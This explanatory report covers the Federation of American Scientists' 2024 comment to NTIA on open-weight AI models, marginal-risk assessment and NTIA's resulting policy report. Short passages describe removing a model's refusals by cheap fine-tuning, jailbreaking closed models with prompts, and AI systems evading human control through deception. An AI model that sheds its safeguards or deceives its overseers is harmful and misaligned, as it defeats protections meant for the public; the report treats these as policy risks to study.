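# The Federation of American Scientists' 2024 comment to NTIA on open-weight AI models

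## What did NTIA ask about open-weight models, and why did it matter?

In early 2024 the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a nonpartisan science policy organisation, answered a public consultation by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) on AI models that anyone can download. NTIA is part of the US Department of Commerce and advises the President on telecommunications and information policy. It works mostly on broadband access and radio spectrum, but President Biden had directed it to recommend a federal policy on these models. FAS urged NTIA to judge them by evidence of the risk they add to what already exists, and to strengthen the government's capacity to evaluate them.

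### Model weights and the consequences of release

An AI model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output. During training, an algorithm uses a very large body of examples to adjust the weights until the model behaves roughly as its developer wants. In the press release that opened the consultation, NTIA (2024) noted that a person who has the weights does not need to train the model from scratch. This can save millions of dollars. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, estimated that training Meta's Llama 2 models, which took 3.3 million hours of computing on specialised chips, would cost around $6 million at the cloud prices of the time.

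Many of the best-known models, including the one behind ChatGPT, are closed, meaning that the company keeps the weights on its own servers and users reach the model through a website or a programming interface. The public can download the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not the developer also releases the code and the training data. Developers can also choose options in between, such as giving the weights only to vetted researchers, releasing a model in stages, or attaching a licence that forbids certain uses, though such licences are hard to enforce.

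Once a model's weights are public, other people can change the model. They can fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new data, such as text in a language the developer neglected. They can also compress it or merge it with other models. NTIA explained in its report after the consultation that all of this takes far less skill and computing power than building a model. But fine-tuning works just as well for removing safeguards. If a developer has trained a model to refuse requests for help with a crime, a user can train the refusals away and share the altered copy.

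Safeguards on closed models can also be bypassed. Users "jailbreak" the models with cleverly worded prompts, and researchers have stripped out protections using fine-tuning services that some companies sell. The difference is partly one of degree, but the developer of a closed model can at least try to respond by blocking an account or restricting a feature, an option that developers of open-weight models have given up.

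People can also run an open-weight model on their own machines. This lets a hospital or a bank use it without sending confidential records to an AI company, which is useful in fields with strict data rules. But the same privacy hides misuse, because the developer sees neither the questions nor the answers. Kapoor and colleagues note that many people run open-weight models through dedicated hosting companies, which know what models their customers are using and could help with some monitoring. NTIA observed that the largest and most heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well legal tools such as takedown requests can work. Oversight is probably weakest for models small enough to run on a personal computer.

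Finally, the developer cannot take the weights back. A website can delete its copy, but people who have already downloaded the weights still have theirs and can share them. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. Even when a developer limits a release, the weights can spread beyond the permitted users, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model in 2023.

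The policy question was difficult because a developer can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous, but not an open-weight one. Any decision to withhold the weights has to come before release, when there is the least evidence about the model's risks. NTIA later conceded that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after the models had been released.

Withholding model weights also has drawbacks. Kapoor and colleagues list several benefits of open weights: outside researchers can examine a model directly, scientists can repeat an experiment on a model that no company will retire, and smaller firms can build products without depending on a few large suppliers. They also acknowledge limits to these benefits. For example, weights alone do not let a researcher trace a model's biases to its training data, and open models do little to make the chip market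 less concentrated.

### The executive order behind the consultation

NTIA did not choose the subject. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed the order that set the terms, the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), a long document on AI safety, competition, civil rights and much else. Section 4.6 deals with models whose weights are widely available. It begins by recognising substantial benefits to innovation alongside substantial security risks, and gives the removal of safeguards as its example of a risk. The President then directed the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the head of NTIA and in consultation with the Secretary of State, to do two things within 270 days, which meant by late July 2024. The first was to consult companies, academics, civil society and others. The second was to send the President a report with recommendations for policy and regulation. (President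 Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.)

Section 4.6 does not cover every downloadable model. It applies to "dual-use foundation models", and the order's definition of that term has several parts, all of which a model must meet:

- its developer trained it on broad data;
- it generally uses self-supervision, which means that it learns from patterns in raw data without people labelling each example;
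- it contains at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that the order also calls weights;
- it is useful across a wide range of contexts;
- it performs at a high level, or someone could easily modify it to do so, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

The order gives three examples of the last condition. A model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, or evade human control through deception.

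The parameter threshold is only a minimum, so a very large but harmless model falls outside the definition. More worryingly, so does a small but dangerous one. NTIA's report gave models with fewer than 10 billion parameters as an example of what the definition leaves out. The phrase about easy modification matters for open weights because developers cannot avoid the definition by pointing to their safeguards. Under the order's explicit terms, a model with technical safeguards still counts. The definition does not specify which evaluation to use or what score would count as a high level of performance at a dangerous task, so applying it to a real model requires someone who can measure that performance.

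The order also set a threshold based on training compute, separate from the parameter count in its definition of dual-use models. Section 4.2 required companies developing potential dual-use models to report to the government. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, this requirement applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The threshold did not directly affect who could publish weights, but NTIA asked the public whether a compute threshold would be useful for regulating that too.

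### The request for comment

On 21 February 2024, NTIA announced a request for comment, a notice inviting anyone to submit written views. It appeared five days later in the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal, under docket number NTIA-2023-0009. Comments were due by 27 March, 30 days after publication. By early April, NTIA (2024) had received 332 comments and made them public.

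The notice contains nine numbered questions with 39 lettered sub-questions. Commenters could answer as few as they liked and raise issues that NTIA had missed. NTIA asked what "open" and "widely available" should mean, and whether a model becomes widely available at 10,000 recipients, at a million, or only when its developer posts it for everyone. It also asked how long it takes for an open model to match a closed one. The answer affects how much a restriction could achieve, because if the gap is short, a capability that only closed models have today will soon be downloadable unless something prevents it.

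In Question 2, NTIA asked how the risks of making model weights widely available compare with the risks of keeping them private. One sub-question covered the ways states or other groups might use open weights to threaten infrastructure, public health, democracy or defence. NTIA asked commenters to compare these dangers with those of closed models and with those of other software and sources of information. In Question 3, it asked for the same comparison of benefits, including those for competition and research. It also asked whether open weights could make AI safer by letting more people study it, and whether their spread helps or harms US national security.

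In Question 5, on technical issues, NTIA asked which evaluations can help determine the risks and benefits of releasing a model's weights. It also asked whether anyone can regain control of weights that are already public, at what cost, and how reliably. Other questions covered licences, the lessons of open-source software, and the release of training data or code alongside the weights.

NTIA addressed the government's own role mainly in question 7, the longest of the nine. It asked what part, if any, the government should play in setting metrics for risk, creating standards for best practice, and "supporting or restricting the availability of foundation model weights". It also asked whether other bodies should help, whether hosting sites such as Hugging Face should refuse models that fail certain safety standards, and who would write those standards. In question 8, NTIA asked how to make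 plans that will survive rapid technical change, and whether there are more robust measures of risk than the amount of computing used in training.

The wording allowed for outcomes ranging from active support for open models to limits on their release. Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, warned in NTIA's announcement that AI in the wrong hands could threaten public safety, while Alan Davidson, who led NTIA, said the accessibility that helps innovation "also poses serious risks". Abroad, the European Union had just negotiated an AI Act that partly exempted open models from its obligations, and the UK's AI Safety Institute had listed widely available weights among its priorities.

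### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of an open-weight model is the risk that releasing its weights adds to what closed models and existing technologies, such as search engines, already pose. For example, if a model can only recite facts about a dangerous virus that are already on Wikipedia, releasing it adds little danger, however alarming its answers look.

Judging models by their marginal risk does not always favour release. Kapoor and colleagues, whose paper is dated one day after NTIA's notice appeared, found a considerable marginal risk in image models that people can fine-tune to make sexual pictures of a particular real person. People had long been able to make such pictures in Photoshop, but the new models require no skill, and users can easily get round the developer's guardrails.

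NTIA did not use the term "marginal risk" in its questions, though the two yardsticks in question 2 amount to much the same comparison. Many commenters did use it. Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, all recommended some version of it, and NTIA reported that commenters generally agreed it was the right framework. NTIA cautioned that a low marginal risk does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe model merely because equally unsafe ones already exist. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still recommends comparing open models with existing tools and closed models, but finds that most evaluations fail to do so systematically.

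### The Federation of American Scientists

Scientists and engineers from the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, founded FAS in November 1945 to press for international control of atomic energy, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Our History* recounts. FAS still works on nuclear weapons, but since 2018 it has also helped outside experts turn their ideas into proposals for government, and it now lists emerging technology and government capacity among its main issues. On 8 February 2024, in *FAS joins US AI Safety Institute Research Consortium* (2024), it announced that it had joined a group convened by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another Commerce agency, to develop methods for evaluating AI systems. The consortium had more than 200 members, so membership did not indicate special access. FAS also answered a request from NIST for information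 about that agency's duties under Executive Order 14110, and its later comment on NIST's draft guidance on misuse describes its past advocacy for federal AI testbeds, which are facilities for trying out AI systems under controlled conditions. That spring it ran an AI Legislation Policy Sprint, an open call for ideas that Congress could enact. Robusto (2024), in *ARI Participates in Federation of American Scientists’ AI Legislation Policy Sprint*, an announcement by one of the participating groups, reported that fifteen proposals were chosen for publication.

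## What did FAS recommend, and how strong is its case?

The full text of the comment by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) was unavailable, and its filing has not been independently confirmed. FAS keeps a web page of its public comments, but the oldest entry is a later 2024 comment on draft guidance from a NIST institute. Only an outline of the comment's two recommendations, on marginal risk and government capacity, was available. It does not give the date, the signatories, the agencies that FAS wanted to act, or FAS's reasons.

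Still, the strength of both ideas depends less on FAS's wording than on arguments and evidence that were public in early 2024.

### How to measure marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues proposed the most detailed method available at the time. It has six steps:

1. Identify the threat: who the attacker is, what they want, and how they would use the model.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open-weight models.
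3. Establish how well society already defends against it, again without open-weight models.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk, compared with existing technology and with closed models.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against whatever risk is new.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

In phishing, for example, a criminal sends a deceptive email to steal a password. A model may write a more convincing email than most criminals could, but this may add less risk than an alarming demonstration suggests. Criminals already send phishing emails in huge numbers, and mail filters and browser warnings catch many of them by checking the sender or the link rather than the prose. To judge the added risk, an assessor would need to know how many more attacks succeed when criminals have an open-weight model, whether a closed model would have served them just as well,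 and whether email providers could adapt.

The method also helps explain why experts disagree. Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier studies each covered only some of the steps and often made different assumptions. One researcher might show that a model can produce something harmful, while another points out that the harm is already common, and both can be right. Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI, sent NTIA a comment that condensed the method to five steps and covered seven areas of risk. Rishi Bommasani, who signed the comment, had also worked on the Kapoor paper.

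Kapoor and colleagues concluded that there was too little research to establish the marginal risk of open-weight models for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. This finding weakens confident claims that the models are dangerous, but it is not evidence that they are safe.

### A worked example: planning a biological attack

The research organisation RAND had published one of the few direct measurements in January 2024. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked teams to play malicious groups planning an attack. The main comparison covered twelve teams, three for each of four scenarios, one of which involved a doomsday cult that wanted a global catastrophe. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, while the other two also had one of two language models, which RAND did not name. Each member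 could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks, and experts then scored the plans on a nine-point scale for biological and operational feasibility.

The researchers found no statistically significant difference between plans made with a model and plans made without one. Scores were low in every group. The models gave some troubling answers, but these generally repeated information already available online. NTIA later cited the study in four endnotes to its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

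The RAND study covers some parts of the six-step method well but barely touches others. It specifies the threat, and its internet-only teams provide a proper baseline for existing risk. Without that baseline, the troubling answers might have looked like proof of danger. But the researchers did not measure how well existing defences, such as checks by suppliers of biological materials, would stop a real group. They also did not compare open-weight models with closed ones, so the study addresses what a language model adds to the internet but not what releasing its weights adds.

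The sample was also small. With only four internet-only plans, a standard statistical test would reliably detect only a very large effect, roughly two standard deviations, and could easily have missed a moderate improvement. And the teams only wrote plans, so the study provides no direct evidence about whether a model would help someone carry out the laboratory work.

OpenAI ran a larger experiment, *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-Aided Biological Threat Creation* (2024), with 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates. Participants were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 did slightly better on average, but the differences were not statistically significant. Together, the two studies were reasonable evidence against a dramatic effect from the models of 2023, but they could not rule out a smaller one. They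 are now mainly of historical interest because the models they tested are several generations old.

They also left out the uses that matter most for open weights. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, in its *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), pointed out that no study had tested a model deliberately trained on relevant material, such as the virology literature. Nor had anyone studied how language models might be used with biological design tools, which are specialised models that help design proteins or genetic sequences. Anyone with a model's weights can attempt such extra training, so a test of the original model may miss much of the risk that release adds.

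The centre's recent example was Evo, a model of DNA. Less than a month after researchers released it, other people had fine-tuned it on data about the protein shells of adeno-associated viruses, which infect humans. This shows how quickly outsiders can extend a model in directions its developers did not choose, though it is not an example of harm, since these viruses are not known to cause disease and are used in gene therapy. Evo has only about 7 billion parameters, too few to count as a dual-use foundation model under the executive order.

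### Can small increases add up?

One objection to marginal risk is that a series of small increases can produce a large one. Suppose a regulator allows any release that raises the chance of a successful attack by no more than 10 percent over what is already available. Ten successive releases that each raise it by 5 percent would all pass, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Together, they would raise the chance by about 63 percent, an increase the regulator would not have allowed in a single release.

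The six-step method partly avoids this problem, because it measures existing harm and defences in a world without open-weight models. An assessor who kept to that baseline would compare the tenth release with the original world and see the whole increase. However, the method also calls for a comparison with closed models, which keep improving. If one company offers a dangerous capability through its website, another can argue that publishing weights with the same capability adds little.

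There is a good reason to let the baseline move somewhat. If an equally capable model is already on thousands of computers, blocking the next one will prevent little harm and still deprive people of the benefits. This reasoning seems right for a single release, but as a general rule it lets every developer justify a release by pointing to somebody else's model, and it can reward the developer who releases first.

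A sensible fix would be to track total risk as well as marginal risk, the amount that a release adds. Marginal risk is useful for deciding whether a particular restriction would achieve anything. Total risk would show when a response is needed, which might be something other than a restriction on models, such as tighter control of laboratory supplies.

### What if the evidence comes too late?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from advanced AI, raised a harder objection about timing in its *Response to NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024). MIRI thought that the AI systems of the time probably did not pose catastrophic risks. But it argued that developers cannot reliably determine what a model will be able to do before they train it, or rule out unexpected capabilities afterwards. Since nobody can undo a release, a policy of waiting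 for evidence of harm could respond too late to a model that does pose a catastrophic risk.

Developers of closed models have more room for error because they can still cut off misuse after release. OpenAI told NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and that this would have been impossible if the hackers had been running the models on their own machines. OpenAI has a commercial interest in keeping its models closed, but its argument holds regardless.

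NTIA offers a partial reply in *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. Open-weight models tend to match the leading closed models months or years later, so closed models can serve as an early warning. If a closed model gives serious help with a weapon, the government has some time to act before anyone can download a similar one.

The length of the warning period is uncertain. In comments that NTIA quotes, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, put it at about a year and a half. The developer Stability AI estimated that it had once been about 28 months but had fallen to between eight and ten. Meta thought no general estimate was possible. Even the longer estimates leave little time to spare. The models in RAND's study were available in the summer of 2023, and the results came out the following January. Under Stability AI's more recent figure,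 a similar study could use up most of the warning period, and the government would still have to decide what to do.

The early warning also depends on closed models gaining new capabilities before open ones do. This was generally true of large language models, but not of biological design tools. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, told NTIA that most such tools were open models from academic laboratories. For these tools, there may be no closed model to study first.

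Another reply is that developers can collect much of the evidence before release. They can test a version without its safeguards, which is closer to what an attacker would have. Removing safeguards is cheap, and NTIA cites research in which doing so for one of Meta's Llama 2 models cost less than $200. Developers can also release in stages. The risk researcher Anthony Barrett recommended to NTIA that they first offer controlled access, and publish the weights only if no substantial harm emerges over a sufficient period. This would give researchers real evidence of misuse while the developer could still respond. It would not fully answer MIRI, because a period of controlled access cannot reveal everything that people will later train a model to do.

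Caution has costs too. CDT (2024), the Center for Democracy and Technology, warned that regulating on the basis of speculative risks could forfeit substantial benefits. A simple calculation shows where the disagreement lies. Suppose that delaying a release for more testing costs society an amount B in lost benefits. Suppose also that there is a probability p that the tests would reveal a danger and so prevent harm of size H. Ignoring other effects, the delay is worthwhile if

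p × H > B.

If the harm H is a pandemic, even a small probability p can justify a delay. But nobody knows p, and someone who can name a large enough H can use this reasoning to justify delaying almost anything. People who stress irreversibility tend to focus on H, while those who ask for evidence tend to focus on p. Marginal risk helps define H by excluding harm that would have happened anyway, but it does not determine who should bear the burden of proof when p is uncertain.

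The Center for Health Security thought the risks were grave enough for the government to prepare export controls on these models, but it did not want the Commerce Department to impose them in 2024. This seems a better response to uncertainty than a ban or waiting, since it would let the government act sooner once it had evidence. But it could only help with models that developers had not yet released.

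MIRI's main concern, that people could lose control of powerful autonomous systems, also fits poorly into the six-step method. With phishing or weapons, an assessor can compare a person who has a model with one who has only a search engine. There is no obvious equivalent when the model itself is the threat. NTIA acknowledged that people can give an open-weight model more permissions than its developer intended, but said the agents of 2024 were too limited for it to discuss the risk in much depth. An assessor may still be able to measure marginal risk here, for example by comparing a released model with the same model under its developer's supervision, but that would require different experiments.

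There is a strong case for using marginal risk to organise evidence, but a much weaker one for making it the sole rule for release decisions, particularly for rare and severe harms, where the evidence will be thin and a mistake permanent.

### The case for government capacity

These weaknesses make the recommendation on government capacity more important. If evidence is hard to collect and there is little time to collect it, somebody needs to have the staff, methods and computing power ready before a worrying model appears.

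Developers can do some of this work, but they have a financial interest in the result. They may also lack information that the government holds, such as classified knowledge about how weapons programmes succeed or fail. Some of the most useful studies might not happen without the government, because a company has little reason to pay for a comparison between its own model, a competitor's and an ordinary search engine, or to test what happens when outsiders combine its model with a biological design tool.

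Even so, capacity alone would not achieve much. Evaluators cannot study a model before release unless the developer gives them access, and finding a danger does not give an agency the legal power to prevent publication. With better tests, someone would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. NTIA acknowledged that marginal risk is extremely hard to quantify, and more staff would only partly solve that problem. The recommendation is sound but incomplete, because it also needs an arrangement for access before release and a prior decision about what the government will do if evaluators find a danger.

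### FAS's later comment on NIST's draft guidance

FAS addressed some of these gaps later in 2024, in its reply to NIST AI 800-1, draft guidance that NIST's US AI Safety Institute had published on 26 July. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) describes the draft as voluntary best practices for developers who want to prevent deliberate misuse. FAS's reply is the best available guide to how it thought about the same problems a few months after advising NTIA, though it does not restate that advice, because the draft covered closed models as well as open ones.

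The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) criticised the draft for not distinguishing marginal risk from absolute risk, which FAS defined as the total misuse risk that a model poses in a specific context. FAS cited Kapoor and colleagues in support of measuring marginal risk, but it did not ask NIST to replace one measure with the other. It also wanted developers to consider a model's "available affordances", meaning the resources and opportunities around it. For instance, a model that can use laboratory software or search the web may be more dangerous than the same model in a plain chat window. FAS's position is close to the two-part approach that the problem of small increases seems to require.

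FAS acknowledged that risk is hard to measure. It praised OpenAI for testing its model with human participants, but noted that the company admitted struggling to turn the results into a meaningful risk threshold. Citing other researchers, FAS recommended qualitative assessments alongside numerical tests. It also called for people with relevant lived experience to help identify how a model might cause harm.

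Some of FAS's other comments bear on irreversible release. FAS commended the draft for acknowledging that sharing a model's weights can significantly limit a developer's options for monitoring and responding to misuse. It also approved of advice to leave a margin of safety between the estimated risk and the risk an organisation is willing to accept, with a larger margin for more severe or less certain harms. It proposed that developers test for safety repeatedly during development and widen access in stages, with a fresh assessment at each stage. These proposals would not guarantee that evidence arrives in time, but more of the assessment would happen before a release becomes irreversible.

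FAS wanted firmer language on stopping dangerous projects. One part of the draft told developers to "plan to adjust" their strategy if misuse risks became unacceptable, while another told them to adjust or halt development until they had dealt with the risk of theft. FAS asked NIST to mention halting in both places. It also wanted developers to document how they would decide that a risk had become unmanageable, based on the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the feasibility of reducing it. It supported this by citing commitments AI companies had made at a summit in Seoul earlier that year, including a promise not to develop or deploy a model at all, in extreme cases, if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds.

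FAS concluded that voluntary guidance is crucial but cannot replace "robust policy and regulation", and it called for a combination of industry practice, government oversight and international cooperation. It did not say what the regulation should require, or whether it should ever stop developers from publishing a model's weights. The following January, NIST's institute published a second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), and invited more comments.

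## How far did NTIA's July 2024 report match what FAS asked for?

NTIA's report matches both of the recommendations in the outline of the FAS comment. NTIA judged open-weight models by their marginal risk, and it told the President that the government needed much more capacity to evaluate them. But many other commenters wanted the same things, and nothing so far shows that NTIA took either idea from FAS.

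### No restrictions for now

NTIA considered three policies: restricting the release of weights, monitoring the models and preparing to respond, or accepting openness and perhaps actively promoting it. It chose monitoring. It concluded that the evidence did not show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. Developers could keep publishing weights, while the government kept the option of stopping them later for some classes of model.

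NTIA rejected a ban partly because researchers learn about open-weight models by using them, so a ban would cut off the evidence needed to judge whether it was wise. NTIA also thought restrictions could slow safety research and push investment and talent to more permissive countries. If those countries kept releasing capable models, the risks would remain. But NTIA also rejected a hands-off policy, because it would leave the government less able to understand or reduce the risks.

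NTIA had little evidence to draw on when it reviewed specific harms. On chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it wrote that no current model gave people more help than they could already find on the internet. The small studies of the time could not support so firm a claim, and on the same page NTIA called the comparison with search engines unclear. An endnote mentions a possible counterexample, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. For cyberattacks, NTIA found the added risk uncertain and thought that help with phishing might be the most significant near-term effect. For disinformation, it found expert opinion mixed, partly because some researchers think false content is harder to distribute than to make.

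NTIA's best-supported finding was that open models add to the risk of AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent, compared with both closed models and older technology. People can now produce so much of this material that it may overwhelm platform moderators and the police. But the models used to make it are small. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that NTIA names, has 860 million parameters, while the executive order's definition of a dual-use foundation model starts at tens of billions. A restriction based on that definition would have missed this harm, which NTIA acknowledged as a drawback of restrictions.

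### Three conditions for a marginal risk

NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met all of these conditions:

1. The risk is greater when a dual-use foundation model's weights are widely available than when they are not.
2. The risk is greater for dual-use foundation models than for other technologies, such as search engines, and for AI models outside the definition, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
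3. The risk comes from models whose weights will become widely available in future, over and above those whose weights already are.

The same test applied to benefits. As an example of marginal risk, suppose a developer plans to publish the weights of a large model that can find mistakes in a recipe for a toxin. Publishing them adds no marginal risk if the developer's closed version already gives the same help to anyone who asks, if a textbook or a much smaller model would do as well, or if people can already download a model that gives this help. The risk would count if the closed version reliably refused such requests and no older or smaller model could answer them.

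NTIA said the comparison with earlier releases mattered most for policies that restrict weights, because restrictions work best on unreleased models. This limit is useful because it leaves room for other responses when many small increases in risk add up.

The comparison with smaller models is more of a problem because, read strictly, it excludes the sexual images, which small models produce. NTIA discussed them anyway, explaining that its section on societal effects extrapolated from models too small to meet the definition. That was sensible, but it means NTIA did not apply its own test consistently. The 10-billion-parameter cut-off is a poor guide even to a model's general ability. NTIA pointed out that Meta's Llama 3 8B, which is too small to qualify, outperforms the qualifying Llama 2 70B on a number of benchmarks.

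NTIA also admitted that risks meeting all the conditions were difficult to assess. Most researchers study models already released, which provides a baseline but cannot directly measure what the next release will add. NTIA's recommendations were largely an attempt to fill this gap.

### Collecting, evaluating and acting on evidence

NTIA proposed that the government first collect evidence, then compare it with thresholds, and act if the risks were high enough.

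To collect evidence, the government would standardise tests and audits. Because NTIA uses closed models as an early warning, the government would encourage audits of certain closed models and require them where it had the authority. It would also decide which models needed testing before their developers published the weights, and would release the results where possible. It would do its own research, for example on the Department of Energy's supercomputers, and support outside researchers with grants or computing time.

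NTIA wanted officials to keep a portfolio of risks, including unlikely ones. For each risk, they would choose indicators, set a threshold for each, and list possible responses in advance. An indicator could be technical, such as an AI agent's ability to manipulate its surroundings, or social, such as how easily people can buy the materials for a weapon.

To evaluate the evidence, officials would track what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining a capability and an open one matching it. The software company Databricks told NTIA that this gap might be closing. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, a submission from the think tank Center for a New American Security, Withers (2024) discussed how rising costs and secrecy might lengthen it. NTIA did not choose between these forecasts, and its plan to keep measuring the gap does not depend on either.

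NTIA accepted training compute as a rough first filter for deciding which models deserved attention, but listed ten factors for officials to consider, including the quality and confidentiality of the training data, the number of people a model affects, and its ability to do things it wasn't trained to do. Judging these factors would take social scientists, lawyers and policy analysts as well as technical specialists, and NTIA urged the government to continue the hiring drive the executive order had begun.

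If the evidence crossed a threshold, the government could restrict access to a model. The strictest rule would forbid all public access, even through the developer's website. A milder one would let people use the model online but not download it. NTIA also listed responses that don't restrict the weights, such as restricting physical materials, improving email filters or limiting access to dangerous datasets. It expected these to be the most effective way to reduce risk in many cases.

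An appendix works through an example in which officials assess whether AI is making it easier to build a weapon. Officials ask how much training a person would need to build it with a model's help, and where the builder could get the materials. If someone with a specialised master's degree could do it with materials from a specialist supplier that faces no legal restrictions, officials would consider restricting the models or the materials. If it took a specialised doctorate and the supplier was lightly regulated, they would do nothing. NTIA stressed that the example only illustrated the process and did not propose actual thresholds.

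The example fits awkwardly with the rest of the report. Somebody with a doctorate might be able to build the weapon without any model, but the grid of responses records only what people can do with one. NTIA did tell experts to consider how much extra help the model gives, but the grid has no place to record this. The grid also treats restricting open weights and restricting access to closed models as a single option, so an agency could not use it to learn whether openness was the problem. Used as written, the grid would measure something closer to absolute risk than to marginal risk.

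### How the documents compare

The outline of the FAS comment contains only two recommendations, too few for a detailed comparison, so the table adds four positions from FAS's later reply to NIST. FAS was responding to a draft that NIST published on 26 July 2024, so its reply came too late to shape NTIA's report. Those four rows can therefore show where the report agrees with FAS, but not whether FAS influenced it.

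| FAS position | Where FAS took it | In NTIA's report? | Relevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge open-weight models by marginal risk | Comment to NTIA (outline) | Adopted | NTIA defines marginal risks and benefits and sets three conditions for them |
| Strengthen the government's capacity to evaluate models | Comment to NTIA (outline) | Adopted | NTIA calls greater capacity a "significant component" of its recommendation |
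| Consider absolute as well as marginal risk | Later reply to NIST | Partly present | NTIA ties intervention to marginal risk, but its weapons example is closer to absolute risk |
| Add qualitative assessments to numerical tests | Later reply to NIST | Partly present | NTIA asks for social indicators and for social scientists, but does not set out qualitative methods |
| Release models in stages, with a new assessment each time | Later reply to NIST | Partly present | NTIA lists mandatory staged release as an option but does not recommend it |
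| Decide in advance when developers should halt work on a model | Later reply to NIST | Absent | NTIA's thresholds concern government action, not a developer's decision to stop |

NTIA contradicted none of these positions. Its agreement was especially clear on capacity, where it acknowledged that the government could not yet track or properly address many of the risks.

NTIA also went further than the FAS outline on capacity. It proposed audits and tests before release, which would give evaluators timely access to models, and it asked officials to link each threshold to possible actions so they would have a plan for a bad result. It also wanted the government to support open models while monitoring them, through research funding, diplomacy and perhaps subsidies. The FAS outline does not cover such support.

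NTIA was much vaguer about when the government should act. In one place it would allow restrictions if the risks "sufficiently" outweighed the benefits, and in another it would consider intervening once marginal risks "substantially" outweighed marginal benefits. These could be quite different standards, and NTIA did not quantify either. It did not say which agency would keep the portfolio of risks, or by when. It expected monitoring to require significant investment but did not estimate the cost. It suggested that the government might be able to restrict weights under existing export law, or might need Congress to act, but did not resolve the question. Some commenters had argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, so this was a serious omission for anyone hoping to use the restrictions quickly.

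Some of this vagueness was reasonable, since a precise threshold set in 2024 could soon have become outdated. But NTIA could have named a responsible agency and a deadline for setting the first thresholds without knowing what they should be. The FAS outline names no agencies either, so it is impossible to tell whether FAS asked for anything more definite.

### What other commenters wanted

Many commenters supported assessing marginal risk. Stanford HAI asked NTIA to compare open models with closed ones and with existing technologies. CDT proposed also comparing them with smaller models that carry similar risks but would be much harder to control. The Open Technology Institute's *OTI Urges NTIA to Encourage the Development of a Strong Open-Source AI* (2024) listed studying marginal risk and describing harms specifically first among its four recommendations.

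These commenters did not all want the same policy. In comments that NTIA quotes, Databricks thought the benefits of open models so clearly outweighed the marginal risks that developers should be free to publish even the most advanced ones. The software trade group BSA wanted any specific policy to wait until people understood the marginal risk better. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security also endorsed using marginal risk, but urged the government to prepare export controls. So a recommendation to use marginal risk is, on its own, weak evidence of whether FAS leaned towards openness or restriction.

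Others opposed restrictions more directly. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, compared the debate to earlier ones over encryption and argued that limits on open models would slow innovation and make the United States less competitive without reducing risk. It also wanted American officials to defend open models abroad. The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, asked NTIA to let open-source AI develop without "arbitrary limitations" on its capabilities.

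On the other side, the Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) recommended better forecasting of when highly capable AI might arrive, and government action to prevent the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. MIRI (2024) was also worried mainly about future systems, since it attributed the safety of current ones largely to their weakness.

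Under NTIA's conclusion, developers kept their freedom to publish model weights, and those who feared future models got a plan for monitoring and the possibility of restrictions. The advocacy group Public Knowledge welcomed the report as support for openness and said NTIA had correctly found that many arguments for restrictions lacked concrete evidence. NTIA did find that, but it was just as clear that the evidence could not rule restrictions out.

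The call for government capacity was not unusual either. It overlaps with the Center for AI Policy's request for monitoring and forecasting. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group (2024) went further and, like FAS, combined government capacity with marginal risk assessment. In a passage that NTIA quotes, it asked for government agencies to carry out marginal risk assessments, fund research on them and use them when buying technology.

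### Is there evidence that FAS influenced NTIA?

NTIA's report does not mention FAS in its main text or first 200 endnotes. Endnote 30 cites 17 commenters to support NTIA's statement that commenters generally agreed with a marginal risk framework, but FAS is not among them.

This is only weak evidence against influence. Those 200 notes name about fifty commenters, and NTIA received 332 comments, so most commenters go unnamed there. The notes to the policy chapter come later, numbered up to at least 286, and any citation of FAS on government capacity would most likely be among them. NTIA could also have used a comment without citing it, since it based the report largely on the whole consultation, including two public events.

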